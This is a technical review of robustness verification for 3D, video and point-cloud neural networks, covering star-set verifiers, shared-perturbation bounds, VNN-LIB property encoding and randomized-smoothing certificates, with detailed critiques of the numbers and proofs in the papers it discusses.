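Tumlin and colleagues ran their test on four-frame digit videos, letting every pixel in every frame change independently by up to 1/255, 2/255 or 3/255. With VolumeStar, they proved 7 of 10 videos robust at each of these radii.

Tumlin and colleagues attribute the three unknown results to over-approximation. One might expect over-approximation to cause more unknown results at larger radii, because a larger set makes more ReLUs unstable, but the number stays constant. The network may instead barely prefer the correct class for those three videos, or a small change may really alter its answer.

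If the same ten videos were used at all three radii, only seven of the 21 proofs are independent, because each proof at 3/255 implies the proofs at 1/255 and 2/255. Ten videos are also too few to estimate a success rate precisely. A verifier that succeeds on half of all videos would succeed on at least seven out of ten about 17% of the time.

The videos in the test are small compared with a medical scan. If their frames have the usual 28 × 28 pixels of MNIST digits, each video has 3,136 values, and storing one generator per value takes about 39 megabytes in total. Tumlin and colleagues describe the test as a demonstration of feasibility and note that more or larger frames need more generators. They give C3D as an example of a larger video network. Its input is normally 16 colour frames of 112 × 112 pixels, or 602,112 values, and storing one generator per value would take about 1.4 terabytes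 in total.

VolumeStar may also lack support for the 3D max pooling that C3D uses. VeriVITAL's list of layers for VolumeStar contains only 3D convolution, average pooling, activation functions and flattening.

### Has NNV verified a 3D medical network?

VeriVITAL's *NNV 3.0 Summary* describes NNV's verification of video and 3D medical networks as "first-of-its-kind", but the documentation supports only the weaker claim that NNV has code for such networks.

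The guide to medical imaging includes a template for classifying volumes. The template loads an unnamed network and an unnamed set of scans and computes the range of each output score, but it stops before comparing the class scores and reports no result. It could plausibly work for small inputs, since the generators for a volume of 28 × 28 × 28 voxels would initially take up about 1.9 gigabytes.

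The same guide recommends two quick checks for flat images before the full computation, and both work equally well for volumes. The first runs the network on the original input, and the second runs it on the darkest and brightest inputs in the set. If either changes the answer, the network is not robust and there is no need to spend hours on a proof.

The medical data that VeriVITAL names consists of 2D images. VeriVITAL's *Conference Tutorials* describes a 2025 tutorial that covered volumes, but the only dataset it names is OrganCMNIST, a collection of 2D organ images. The medical segmentation results that Tumlin and colleagues cite are for lung X-rays and come from NNV's probabilistic mode. VeriVITAL's *Supported Architectures & Layers* lists upsampling convolutions for ImageStar but not for VolumeStar, so NNV may not yet be able to handle a 3D U-Net.

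One earlier claim about volumes comes from a November project poster by Johnson, Oguz and colleagues (2024), *Generative Neural Network Verification in Medical Imaging Analysis*. They announce the first formal verification of medical image segmentation and say the work extends to 3D MRI data, where the task is to find multiple sclerosis lesions. But they don't specify the network, input size, running time or number of verified voxels. A 2D network can segment an MRI scan one slice at a time, so the poster does not establish that anyone passed a set of volumes through 3D convolutions.

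The poster still weakens Stuart and Duggirala's claim that their 2025 study was the first to verify neural network robustness on medical images. Their statement that no earlier work was tailored to U-Nets is also doubtful, because Kouvaros and colleagues (2023) had already studied verifying U-Nets with upsampling convolutions and concatenation. The kidney study's detailed account of verifying a 3D medical segmentation network, with voxel counts, running times and failures, does seem to be new.

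## Using perturbations shared between voxels

If every voxel of a 32 × 32 × 32 scan can change independently, a proof must cover changes in 32,768 variables. Real disturbances can often be described with far fewer variables, because a single cause changes many voxels together. A verifier that uses these shared variables has a smaller set of perturbations to cover, and can sometimes prove robustness where a verifier that treats voxels as independent returns "unknown".

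### One variable for many voxels

Beam hardening is an example from CT. The body absorbs the low-energy part of an X-ray beam first, so the rays that cross its thick middle become more penetrating than the rest, and the middle of the slice looks less dense than it is. Stuart and Duggirala model this by giving voxel i the value xᵢ − gᵢt, where xᵢ is the original value, t is the darkening at the centre, and gᵢ falls from 1 at the centre to 0 at the edges. If t is 50, a voxel with g = 0.5 loses 25 units. Almost the whole slice changes, but t is the only free variable.

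Suppose t ranges from 0 to 50. The smallest box containing all these scans also contains scans in which one voxel near the centre loses nearly 50 units and its neighbour loses none. Beam hardening never produces such speckled scans, but a proof over the box has to cover them.

A patch that repeats across frames is another shared perturbation. A sticker on the car ahead appears in every frame of a video, and a scanner fault might add the same error at the same position in every slice. A patch of 5 × 5 pixels in 30 colour frames has 2,250 variables if each value changes independently, but 75 if the change is the same in every frame.

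Varghese and colleagues built ST-Bench, a benchmark for such changes. It uses an object detector to track objects through a video, and allows changes only inside the boxes around them. Requiring exactly the same change in every frame is still a simplification, because a sticker on a car covers more pixels as the car gets closer.

### The first-layer bound

In June 2026 Varghese and colleagues presented Spatio-Temporal Bound Propagation (STBP), which uses the shared variables to tighten the bounds on the first convolution. One output of that convolution is a weighted sum of voxels plus a bias. If voxel i changes by δᵢ, the output changes by

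w₁δ₁ + w₂δ₂ + … + wₙδₙ.

If each δᵢ can independently take any value between −ε and ε, the largest change is ε(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|), which occurs when every δᵢ has size ε and the same sign as its weight. IBP gives exactly this value, so no other method can improve on its first-layer bounds for independent changes.

Now suppose the voxels fall into groups, and all the voxels in group r change by the same amount d_r. The output changes by α₁d₁ + … + α_q d_q, where α_r is the sum of the weights in group r. If d_r lies between −ε_r and ε_r, the largest change is

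ε₁|α₁| + … + ε_q|α_q|.

This bound is exact too, because the groups can still vary independently. The weights within a group are now added before taking the absolute value, so weights of opposite sign cancel.

A filter that covers two slices with weights +1 and −1 outputs 0.2 where the voxels are 0.6 and 0.4. Independent changes of up to 0.1 can raise one voxel and lower the other, which shifts the output by up to 0.2 in either direction. In general, independent changes of up to ε can shift the output by up to 2ε. A shared change raises or lowers both voxels by the same amount, so the output stays the same.

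If two voxels both have weight +1, the largest shift is 2ε whether or not they share a perturbation. Varghese and colleagues prove that sharing tightens the bound when the voxels' weights have opposite signs. Sharing therefore helps with filters that compare neighbouring slices, but not with filters that average them.

On videos of handwritten digits, the bounds were about 1.2 times narrower than with ordinary IBP after the first convolution, and 1.16 to 1.23 times narrower in later layers. If a filter spanned three frames and its weights were independent random numbers centred on zero, the bounds would be about √3 ≈ 1.7 times narrower. The measured gain was smaller, probably because trained filters tend to give neighbouring frames weights of the same sign.

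As published, STBP only allows tied voxels to change by equal amounts, so it cannot represent the tapering pattern of beam hardening. Extending it to unequal changes is easy. If voxel i has weight wᵢ and darkens by gᵢt, the coefficient of t in the output is −Σwᵢgᵢ. For two neighbouring voxels with g = 1 and g = 0.9 and weights +1 and −1, the output changes by −0.1t. As t runs from 0 to 50, the output varies over a range of 5 units, compared with 95 if the two voxels could darken independently by up to 50 and 45 units.

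Varghese and colleagues say that their formula gives much tighter first-layer bounds than zonotopes, which are star sets whose weights vary independently between fixed limits. That is true only if the zonotope has a separate generator for every voxel. A star set with one generator per shared variable gives the same first-layer bounds as the formula. The template that Tumlin and colleagues use for volumes allows shared generators, although every voxel varies independently in VeriVITAL's guide.

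### Continuing through the network

After the first layer, STBP can continue with ordinary intervals. This takes little computation but ignores dependencies between neurons, so the second layer can introduce the same loss of precision that STBP avoided in the first.

A star set would preserve the dependencies between voxels. Varghese and colleagues reject this approach as too computationally demanding, partly because a video needs one generator per input value. That reason does not apply when a few variables control the whole perturbation, but ReLUs would still add generators, as happened in the TensorStar runs with beam hardening.

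STBP's second method uses Lipschitz constants, which bound the distance between a network's outputs relative to the distance between its inputs. An affine layer multiplies the distance between two inputs by at most its spectral norm, and a ReLU never increases it. Multiplying the spectral norms of the layers after the first gives a Lipschitz constant L for that part of the network. If the first-layer outputs stay within distance R of their central values, each class score stays within L × R of its value at the centre.

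Varghese and colleagues find R by multiplying the largest change in any first-layer neuron by √d, where d is the number of neurons in that layer. If the layer has 1,048,576 neurons that can each change by 0.001, R is 0.001 × 1,024 ≈ 1.02. With L = 1, a score could then change by about 1.02.

A patch may affect only a small part of the layer. If only 100 neurons can change, the true limit on the distance is √100 × 0.001 = 0.01, about a hundred times smaller. A program that uses each neuron's actual range could therefore prove much more about small patches than the printed formula can.

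The Lipschitz method is sound only if the spectral norms are not underestimated. Programs often estimate them by power iteration, which approaches the true value from below, so anyone relying on such a certificate should check how the code computes the Lipschitz constant L.

### Did the compared methods face the same changes?

Varghese and colleagues compared STBP with IBP and with CROWN-IBP, which uses intervals for the hidden layers and linear bounds for the final scores. They tested it on several small 3D convolutional networks:

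- one for SynapseMNIST3D, a set of brain-tissue volumes, each classified as showing an excitatory or an inhibitory synapse
- one for five activities from UCF-101, a collection of video clips
- one that sorts driving videos into three classes of steering angle
- one for ten-frame videos of handwritten digits.

The table shows certified accuracy, and STBP uses the Lipschitz method throughout.

| Data | Ordinary accuracy | ε | IBP | CROWN-IBP | STBP, no patch | STBP, patch |
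|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synapses, 32³ | 72.88% | 0.01 | 0% | 0% | 1.12% | 72.88% |
| Synapses, 32³ | 72.88% | 0.001 | 19.77% | 71.75% | 72.88% | 72.88% |
| Synapses, 64³ | 73.01% | 0.001 | 0% | 8.24% | 0% | 33.33% |
| Synapses, 64³ | 73.01% | 0.0001 | 73.01% | 73.01% | 73.01% | 73.01% |
| UCF-101 | 74.41% | 0.001 | 0% | 2.07% | 18.36% | 19.36% |
| UCF-101 | 74.41% | 0.0001 | 20.03% | 49.93% | 48.6% | 61.9% |
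| Driving | 84.24% | 0.01 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 84.24% |
| Driving | 84.24% | 0.001 | 0% | 5.61% | 74.26% | 84.24% |
| Digits, ten frames | 91.3% | 0.01 | 0% | 15.8% | 83.2% | 89.2% |

The methods were not all tested against the same perturbations. In the last column, only the voxels inside a patch can change, while IBP and CROWN-IBP appear to cover changes anywhere in the input. The paper's main results table compares CROWN-IBP only with the patch version of STBP. The results without patches, which are in an appendix, are more mixed. STBP does much better on driving and digits, but CROWN-IBP does better on the larger synapse volumes and slightly better on UCF-101 at ε = 0.0001.

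Even without patches, STBP and IBP probably cover different sets of inputs, because STBP shares perturbations between frames and IBP perturbs each frame independently. When IBP succeeds, its proof therefore covers more inputs than STBP's. Varghese and colleagues describe the perturbation budgets as identical, but only ε is the same. They also call shared changes a "strictly more powerful adversary", which is backwards, because IBP's independent changes already include every shared change of size ε.

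The comparison also omits the full CROWN method because it ran out of memory even on the smallest network, which takes only 320 input values. Even if each layer had 32 channels, linear bounds between two layers would need about 0.4 gigabytes per video, and each graphics card had 48 gigabytes. Processing many videos at once is a more likely cause of the memory failure than the method itself.

The paper's text does not always match its tables. The text reports robust accuracy above 85% for driving and medical imaging, but certified accuracy cannot exceed ordinary accuracy, which was 84% for driving and 73% for medical imaging.

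The patches are also much fainter than real stickers, which can change a pixel by nearly 1 on a 0-to-1 scale. Even with the patch restriction, STBP certified only 7.24% on driving and 2.6% on UCF-101 at ε = 0.1. Varghese and colleagues tried patch sizes from 1 to 10 but do not say which size these figures refer to.

Each proof also covers only one patch position. A 5 × 5 patch has 784 possible positions in a 32 × 32 frame. At the reported 0.18 seconds per driving video, checking them all for one video would take under two and a half minutes, so this limitation is easy to remove.

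The smallest values of ε have the same problem as the pixel box on an occupancy grid. On a scale from 0 to 1, one step of an 8-bit image is about 0.004, so a set of radius 0.001 around an 8-bit scan contains no other 8-bit scan. This applies less strictly to the videos, which Varghese and colleagues shrank to 32 × 32 pixels, because resizing can produce values between the steps.

### The synapse networks may always give the same answer

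About 73% accuracy on a two-class task is no better than always choosing the larger class if that class contains 73% of the samples. A network that did this would also be perfectly robust, because no change to the scan could alter its answer, so certifying its robustness would not show that it can classify scans.

Varghese and colleagues do not report the class balance, but their networks' accuracies are suspiciously similar. The network for 32³ volumes classified 129 of 177 samples correctly, and the one for 64³ volumes 257 of 352. These are probably the dataset's standard validation and test sets. Both accuracies are about 73%, as close as the sample counts allow, even though the networks took inputs of different sizes. Two networks that always chose the larger class would produce this result if both sets had the same class balance.

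Counting how often each network predicts each class would easily settle the question. The same check is worth running on the driving network, because cars mostly drive straight ahead and one steering class may dominate.

The different sample counts also make it hard to compare the two resolutions. The fall from 72.88% to 33.33% at ε = 0.001 could partly reflect a different choice of volumes. No whole number of volumes out of 352 gives 33.33%, but 59 out of 177 does, so the patch result for the larger volumes may come from different samples than the rest of its row. UCF-101 has a similar inconsistency. It has a figure of 2.07%, but every percentage of 500 clips should be a multiple of 0.2.

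### The comparison with VideoStar

Varghese and colleagues also compare STBP with VideoStar, the star-set method for videos, on 16-frame videos made from pictures of German traffic signs.

| | ε = 1/255 | ε = 2/255 | ε = 3/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VideoStar, share verified | 91.16% | 74.88% | 57.21% |
| STBP with sampling, share reported robust | 99.98% | 93.1% | 91.2% |
| VideoStar, time per video | 222 s | 460 s | 1,044 s |
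| STBP with sampling, time per video | 0.10 s | 0.13 s | 0.17 s |

The STBP rows come from a third version of the method, which is not sound. It draws an ellipsoid around the possible outputs of the first layer, runs the rest of the network on random points from the ellipsoid's surface (75 per video in the digit experiment), and records the smallest and largest scores. This is closer to testing the network with random noise than to a proof. Varghese and colleagues acknowledge that a finite sample gives no guarantee and call the results an estimate.

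They also argue that the estimate approaches the true bounds as the number of points grows, because a continuous function takes its extreme values on the boundary. Many networks, however, take extreme values in the interior. For example, −ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) equals −1 at z = −1 and z = 1 but rises to 0 at z = 0. Sampling the boundary would miss that maximum, so even an unlimited number of points would not make the method sound.

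The networks and computers differed too. Varghese and colleagues trained their own network, which reached 71.23% accuracy, and copied VideoStar's results from its paper, which reports 87.5%. They reason that different hardware cannot explain a more than thousandfold gap in running time. That is plausible, because VideoStar solves linear programs for each neuron. But of the two methods, only VideoStar produces proofs. The useful comparison would be between VideoStar and one of the two sound versions of STBP, but they give no results for those versions on traffic signs.

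The 99.98% is also impossible as a share of 215 videos, the stated number. One failure would give 99.5%.

### Can VNN-LIB express beam hardening?

Most verifiers read the properties they check from files in the standard VNN-LIB format. Stuart and Duggirala write that this format cannot represent beam hardening, because the changes in different voxels depend on a common variable. But the common variable is not needed.

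Suppose the centre voxel has an original value of 120 and darkens by 50 to 51 units. Its new value x_c lies between 69 and 70, and t = 120 − x_c. A voxel with an original value of 100 and g = 0.5 then has the value

100 − 0.5(120 − x_c) = 40 + 0.5x_c.

This equation contains only input values. One such equation for each of the other voxels describes the whole set.

VNN-LIB could probably already express these equations when Stuart and Duggirala published their paper. In *Supporting Standardization of Neural Networks Verification with VNN-LIB and CoCoNet*, Demarchi, Guidotti and colleagues (2023) describe properties as constraints on the network's input and output variables, written in the language of general logic solvers. But in *VNN-LIB 2.0*, Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) point out that the first version of VNN-LIB had no precise grammar and that verifiers read it in incompatible ways.

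The second version has a formal grammar, which clearly allows sums, products and equations between input values. Roy and colleagues note that its arithmetic operations are the same as in the first version. Every variable must still belong to a declared network, so a user cannot introduce t on its own. However, one query can now contain several networks, so a user could declare a small network that turns t into a scan and require its outputs to equal the U-Net's inputs.

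Stuart and Duggirala's complaint is more convincing about the tools than about the format. Many verifiers accept only a lower and an upper limit for each input, even when the format allows more. *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard* (Daggitt, 2025) announced named subsets of the language and a standard command for listing what a verifier supports. VNN-LIB's *Solver Database* collects these lists, so users can check what a tool supports before writing thousands of equations.

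### Adding a layer before the network

Another option is to avoid the equations by adding a layer before the network, as Cohen and colleagues do for image rotations. This layer takes t as its input and outputs the darkened scan. It is an ordinary affine layer with weights −gᵢ and biases xᵢ. The combined network has a single input between 50 and 51, so any verifier that accepts boxes can read it.

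VeriS, presented in 2026 in *Verifying Structural Robustness of Deep Neural Network*, does this for filters and time shifts. In one example, an echo filter turns the signal (1, 2, 3, 4) into (1, 2.5, 4, 3). The added layer has one input z between 0 and 1, and outputs

(1, 2, 3, 4) + z(0, 0.5, 1, −1).

At z = 0 the signal is unchanged, and at z = 1 the echo is at full strength. A proof covers every strength in between, but not echoes with a different delay.

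With limits of 30 to 60 seconds per problem, VeriS solved 3,342 of 3,564 filter problems (94%) on speech, heart signals and flat images. It found proofs for 2,582, or 72% of all the problems, and counterexamples for the other 760.

Time shifts were harder, with 49% of 1,944 problems solved. The added layers need three ReLUs for every pair of positions in the signal, which produced networks of up to 48 million neurons. The same construction for a volume of 32,768 voxels would need about 3.2 billion ReLUs, unless it left out pairs too far apart to affect each other. Beam hardening needs no ReLUs because it is linear in t.

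Having a single input, t, greatly reduces the memory that linear bounds need. If each of the 32,768 voxels is a separate input, the coefficients for a layer of about a million neurons take up 137 gigabytes. With t as the only input, a verifier that carries its bounds forward needs one coefficient per neuron, or about 4 megabytes. The verifier can also split the range of t into small pieces.

The bound depends on whether the verifier merges the added layer with the convolution before computing intervals. In the earlier example of two slices with weights +1 and −1, the added layer gives both voxels the same change d. If IBP first computes an interval for each voxel, the intervals don't record that the changes are equal, so the bound again allows the output to shift by 2ε. If the verifier merges the layers first, d cancels and the shift is 0. The merged calculation gives exactly STBP's first-layer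 bound, so a user can get the interval version of STBP from any IBP tool by merging the two layers before running the tool.

Some disturbances have no simple formula. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) gives the example of snow in a photograph, and uses a trained generative model as the added network. A few inputs to the model control the disturbance, and the verifier checks a range of values for them. The tests used small 2D images, but the same approach could describe the blur from a patient who moves during a scan. The proof would cover only blur that the model can generate, so its usefulness would depend on how well the model matches real scans.

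Even with these added layers, the tool must still support the operations inside the network, such as 3D convolution. Nobody seems to have published a beam-hardening proof that uses an added layer, and trying one on the kidney network would be a natural next experiment. Stuart and Duggirala's verifier took 15 to 84 hours to cover a range of one unit in a single slice, so covering the range from 50 to 150 units in 100 such pieces would take between two months and a year.

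## Certifying by a vote over random copies of the input

The verifiers so far follow a set of inputs through the network, so every new operation needs its own bound. Randomized smoothing only has to run the network. It makes many randomly altered copies of an input, classifies each one and returns the class with the most votes. If the vote is clear enough, probability theory guarantees that no change to the input below a certain size can alter the winner. This guarantee does not depend on what happens inside the network, so it applies to max pooling, alignment networks and networks that choose neighbours. *3DeformRS* used randomized smoothing on PointNet++, DGCNN and CurveNet, which gathers features along curves through the point cloud.

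### What a vote gives up

The guarantee applies to the vote, not the network itself, so anyone who relies on it must also use the vote in operation, running the network hundreds or thousands of times for each object. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point out that these runs can happen in parallel and need only enough memory to hold the model. Bound propagation typically needs a single pass but far more memory.

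The guarantee also holds only with a stated confidence, because nobody can classify every possible random copy. Suppose the network classifies all 1,000 sampled copies as a chair. If it classified less than 99.3% of all possible copies that way, a unanimous result would occur less than once in a thousand tries. This gives 99.9% confidence that the true share is at least 99.3%, but it does not show that the share is 100%. *3DeformRS* uses 1,000 copies and a failure probability of 0.001.

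This confidence refers to the random sampling in one certification and does not mean that 99.9% of the changed inputs are safe. If the estimated shares are right, the guarantee covers every change within the certified size, including the worst one an attacker could choose.

### Samples that miss the changed points

PointGuard (Liu, Jia and Gong, 2021) certifies against added, deleted and modified points. Each vote is based on only a small random sample of the cloud, so a few changed points affect only a few votes.

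Suppose a cloud has 1,024 points, each sample contains 16 of them drawn without replacement, and an attacker moves 10 points to any positions. The chance that a sample misses all 10 is

(1,014/1,024) × (1,013/1,023) × … × (999/1,009) ≈ 0.854.

These samples are identical before and after the attack, so they give the same votes. The other 14.6% contain at least one modified point. In the worst case, they all switch from "chair" to "lamp". The share for "chair" then falls by 14.6 percentage points and the share for "lamp" rises by the same amount, so a gap of more than about 29 points guarantees that "chair" still wins. A vote of 70% to 30%, for example, could change to 55.4% to 44.6% at worst.

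Deleting points does less damage. It removes 14.6% of the possible samples but creates no new ones, so a gap of 14.6 percentage points is enough. Adding 10 points creates new samples, which make up 14.5% of the enlarged total and could all be classified as "lamp". The old samples keep their labels but make up only 85.5% of that total, so the gap must exceed 14.5/0.855 ≈ 17 percentage points.

The last column of the table shows how many changes a unanimous vote of 1,000 samples can tolerate at 99.9% confidence.

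| Change | Gap needed for 10 points | Most points tolerated |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted | 14.6 points | 238 |
| Added | 17.0 points | 44 |
| Modified | 29.3 points | 42 |

The 238 deleted points are 23% of the cloud, close to the 25% limit in Wicker and Kwiatkowska's attack on PointNet. But each vote here comes from classifying a sample of 16 points. Using smaller samples allows the result to tolerate more changes, but makes each vote less accurate.

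The vote shares alone hardly allow better counts, because a network with the same shares could switch to the runner-up on every affected sample. PointGuard tightens the argument slightly by noting that each share is a whole number of samples divided by the total, but this makes no practical difference with about 6 × 10³⁴ possible samples of 16 points. Estimating the shares from a limited number of runs weakens the guarantee much more than this refinement strengthens it.

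### Fixed groups instead of random samples

*PointCert* removes the uncertainty by using a hash of each point's coordinates to assign it to one fixed group. The network classifies each group once, and each classification counts as one vote. The count is exact, so the guarantee is deterministic, but it still covers only the outcome of the vote, not the network's prediction on the whole cloud.

Adding or deleting a point changes one group, while modifying a point can change two, the one it leaves and the one it joins. Suppose 70 of 100 groups vote "chair" and 20 vote "lamp". Each changed group can switch from "chair" to "lamp", which reduces the 50-vote gap by two. "Chair" therefore still leads by at least two votes after up to 24 added or deleted points, or up to 12 modified points.

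Neither method helps when every point moves slightly. A shift of 0.0001 in all 1,024 points counts as 1,024 modifications, and it also gives nearly every point a new hash. Measurement error moves points in this way, so it needs a different certificate.

### FreqCert and the missing step in its proof

*Certified L2-Norm Robustness of 3D Point Cloud Recognition in the Frequency Domain* (Zhou, Wang and Chen, November 2025) presents FreqCert, which is meant to fill this gap. It limits the Euclidean length of all the points' movements taken together.

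1. Connect each point to its nearest neighbours and compute the resulting graph's frequency patterns. Low frequencies vary slowly across the object, and high frequencies vary quickly.
2. For each point, find which of the first 128 patterns is strongest there.
3. Divide the patterns into 32 bands. For each band, draw 128 points, favouring those whose strongest pattern lies near the middle of the band.
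4. Classify the 32 smaller clouds and take a majority vote.

On ModelNet40, Zhou and colleagues report certificates for total movements of up to 0.12, while ordinary randomized smoothing certified nothing beyond 0.02.

The proof has a serious gap. It relies on the claim that most of the smaller clouds keep their votes because a small movement leaves most points in the same bands. But the points in those clouds have still moved, so the network may classify the clouds differently. All 32 votes could change even if every point stayed in its band. Ruling this out would require proving the network robust on each smaller cloud, which is the original problem.

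The formula for the radius also contains an algebraic error. The limit on each point's movement has √128 in the denominator, but Zhou and colleagues put the root in the numerator when they add up these limits. The printed radius is therefore 64 times as large as their limits support. The reported values should not count as certificates until someone repairs the proof.

The comparison with randomized smoothing is also misleading. The baseline adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to every coordinate, which scatters the points of an object of radius 1 far from its surface. *TPC* (Chu, Li and Li, 2022) also used ordinary Gaussian smoothing for small movements, but trained its networks on noisy copies. It reached a certified accuracy of 77.3% at a total movement of 0.1, with 256 points per cloud.

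FreqCert may still be a useful defence. Under a gradient attack with a total movement of 1.25, PointNet classified 78.9% of objects correctly with FreqCert and 74.8% with DUP-Net, a defence that removes stray points and then fills in the cloud. This result does not depend on the proof, but it covers only the attack tested.

### Adding noise to the angle

Noise on the coordinates is poorly suited to certifying rotation. If 1,024 points lie 0.5 from the axis, a turn of 3 degrees moves each by about 0.026, and the total movement is 0.026 × √1,024 ≈ 0.84. That is more than eight times the 0.1 in the test by Chu and colleagues. *3DeformRS* and TPC randomise the angle instead. Each copy is the whole object turned by a random amount, so the certificate is an angle and does not shrink as the number of points grows.

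The radius follows from the same kind of overlap as in PointGuard. Suppose the random angles are uniform between −20 and 20 degrees. If an attacker first turns the object by 4 degrees, its copies lie between −16 and 24 degrees. The two ranges overlap in 36 of their 40 degrees, or 90%, and the copies in the overlap are identical, so each class's share of the vote can change by at most 10 percentage points.

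In general, let the angles lie between −λ and λ, and let the attacker turn the object by δ. The ranges then differ by a fraction δ/(2λ). If the winner's share is p_A and the runner-up's is p_B, the winner keeps at least p_A − δ/(2λ), and the runner-up gets at most p_B + δ/(2λ). The winner stays ahead as long as

δ < λ(p_A − p_B).

With λ = 20 degrees and a vote of 95% to 5%, the certified radius is 20 × 0.9 = 18 degrees.

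If the angles cover the full circle, the result is stronger than this formula suggests. Turning the object leaves the set of random copies unchanged, so the true vote shares are the same at every angle. Even a narrow lead is enough, provided there are enough samples to establish which class leads.

For parameters without a natural limit, such as shear, the methods use Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. The radius is then

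(σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)),

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the point below which a share p of the standard normal distribution lies. A vote of 99% to 1% gives 2.33σ. A unanimous vote of 1,000 copies gives only 2.46σ, because the shares are uncertain, and reaching 4σ would take about 218,000 unanimous copies. Increasing σ enlarges the radius but makes the copies harder to recognise.

*3DeformRS* measured four networks this way on ModelNet40 and on ScanObjectNN, a dataset of scanned real objects. The table shows the average certified angle for rotation about the vertical axis.

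| Network | ModelNet40 | ScanObjectNN |
|---|---|---|
| PointNet | 151° | 17° |
| PointNet++ | 83° | 22° |
| DGCNN | 74° | 18° |
| CurveNet | 44° | 29° |

PointNet leads on ModelNet40 because it was the only one of these networks trained on objects rotated about the vertical axis. On ScanObjectNN, where it had no such training, it came last. In a separate experiment, training PointNet++ and DGCNN on deformed objects generally raised their certified accuracy and changed their ordinary accuracy by less than 1.5 percentage points.

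### Three classes of transformation

The derivation assumed that the attacker's angle and the random angle add together. A deployed system receives an already deformed object, so it can only apply its random deformation after the attacker's. Chu and colleagues classify transformations by what happens when one is applied after another.

- **Additive:** the parameters add. A turn of 10 degrees about the vertical axis followed by one of 5 degrees is a turn of 15 degrees. Shearing and twisting along a fixed axis behave the same way, so the formulas above apply directly.
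- **Composable:** two transformations make another of the same type, but the parameters do not simply add. Two rotations about different axes make a single rotation, but its axis and angle depend on both in a complicated way.
- **Indirectly composable:** the combination may not be of the same type at all. Tapering by θ₁ and then θ₂ multiplies x and y by (1 + θ₁z)(1 + θ₂z). The product contains a z² term, which no single taper produces.

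For tapering and for rotations about any axis, TPC goes back to adding noise to the coordinates. It certifies the vote at a grid of parameter values, then shows that moving from any value in between to the nearest grid value shifts the cloud by less than the certified radius. Take a cloud of 64 points inside a sphere of radius 1 and tapers between −0.2 and 0.2. Changing the taper by a small amount moves each point by at most half that amount. With nine evenly spaced values, every taper is within 0.025 of one of them, so the whole cloud moves by at most √64 × 0.025/2 = 0.1. If TPC certifies the vote at each of the nine values with a radius of more than 0.1, the certificates cover the whole range.

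Certifying rotations about any axis requires a three-dimensional grid of rotations. For 64 points at distance 1 from the centre and angles up to 10 degrees, the printed rule requires about 51,000 rotations at a certified movement of 0.1, each with its own vote. Sampling therefore does not avoid, for these rotations, the rapid growth that affects 3DCertify when it splits the range of angles.

*3DeformRS* also applies the additive formulas to three-axis rotation, tapering and general affine maps, where this distinction creates a problem. Its certificates for these deformations cover a vote over copies made by randomly deforming the original object with shifted parameters. A deployed system does not have the original object, so it would vote over different copies. The difference is small for small deformations, but a proof has to account for it.

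### How TPC compares with 3DCertify

The table gives certified accuracy on ModelNet40 with 64 points per cloud. The 3DCertify column uses that method's DeepG3D bounds. Chu and colleagues recalculated the figures in this column to count misclassified objects as failures, so they are lower than the percentages in the 3DCertify paper.

| Transformation | Range | TPC | 3DCertify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation, vertical axis | ±60° | 83.8% | 81.0% |
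| Rotation, vertical axis | ±180° | 81.3% | – |
| Rotation, three axes | ±5° | 69.2% | 49.6% |
| Shear | 0.03 | 83.4% | 59.8% |
| Twist | ±20° | 83.8% | 20.3% |
| Twist | ±180° | 64.3% | – |
| Taper | ±0.2 | 76.5% | 23.9% |
| Twist, taper and rotation | 20°, 0.2, 1° | 63.1% | 4.6% |

TPC limits the combined length of the two shear parameters to 0.03, while 3DCertify lets each vary by 0.03. This slight difference does not affect the conclusion, because TPC still reached 82.2% with a limit of 0.1, which allows every shear in 3DCertify's set.

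Training accounts for an unknown part of TPC's advantage. Chu and colleagues trained a separate network for each transformation, using objects deformed in that way, and also trained it to classify copies of the same input consistently. 3DCertify used a network trained only on rotations about the vertical axis. TPC's gain is smallest for that rotation and largest for twists, tapers and their combination.

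Training is a less likely explanation for the effect of cloud size. 3DCertify certifies fewer objects as clouds grow. For rotations of ±3° about the vertical axis, it reached 32.3% at 1,024 points, while TPC reached 90.5%. For ±180°, TPC's accuracy rose from 73.6% at 16 points to 83.8% at 1,024. More points make the network more accurate, and TPC doesn't rely on a pooling bound that loosens as points are added.

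TPC also works for part segmentation. On 64-point clouds, it certified the correct label for 86.1% of points under rotations of ±10°, compared with 84.8% for 3DCertify. It certified 70.8% of points under any rotation about the vertical axis.

### "Three times larger and 20 times faster"

*3DeformRS* claims in its abstract a certificate three times larger than that of earlier work, computed 20 times faster, for 3-degree rotations of 1,024-point clouds. The two figures come from different experiments, and both are easy to misread.

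"Three times larger" refers to the number of objects certified, not the angle. At 3 degrees and 1,024 points, 3DeformRS certified 100% of the correctly classified objects and 3DCertify certified 37.1%, a ratio of 2.7.

The speed comparison used clouds of 64 points. On a CPU alone, 3DCertify took about 13,000 seconds for rotations of 1 degree and 89,000 for 10 degrees. 3DeformRS took about 40 seconds per noise level. At the 100 noise levels assumed in the comparison, it would take 4,000 seconds, making it about 3 times faster than 3DCertify at 1 degree and 20 times faster at 10. But the experiments used at most 18 noise levels, which would make it about 18 times faster at 1 degree and 120 times faster at 10, so the abstract may understate the speedup.

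A more serious problem is that 3DeformRS reports, for each object, the largest radius found at any noise level. Each level defines a different voting network, so the 100% may combine certificates from up to 18 networks. In a deployed system, the level has to be chosen before anyone knows which one suits the object. If the level depends on the object, an attacker who changes the object could also change the level, and the certificate does not cover that. Trying 18 levels also gives 18 chances of an unlucky random sample, so the failure probability for one object could be as high as 1.8% instead of 0.1%.

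### Why the two guarantees are not equivalent

Even in a perfect comparison, the certified shares would measure different things. 3DCertify proves that the network itself gives the same answer at every angle in the range. Randomized smoothing certifies the network's vote over random copies of the input, and it can do so even when the network on its own gives the wrong answer.

Suppose a network recognises a chair at every angle except between 1.4 and 1.5 degrees. If the random angles range from −10 to 10 degrees, only 0.5% of copies fall in the bad interval, and the vote is 99.5% to 0.5%. The certified radius is 10 × 0.99 = 9.9 degrees. That radius is correct for the vote, but the network alone gives the wrong answer at 1.45 degrees, so 3DCertify could never certify it for rotations of up to 3 degrees.

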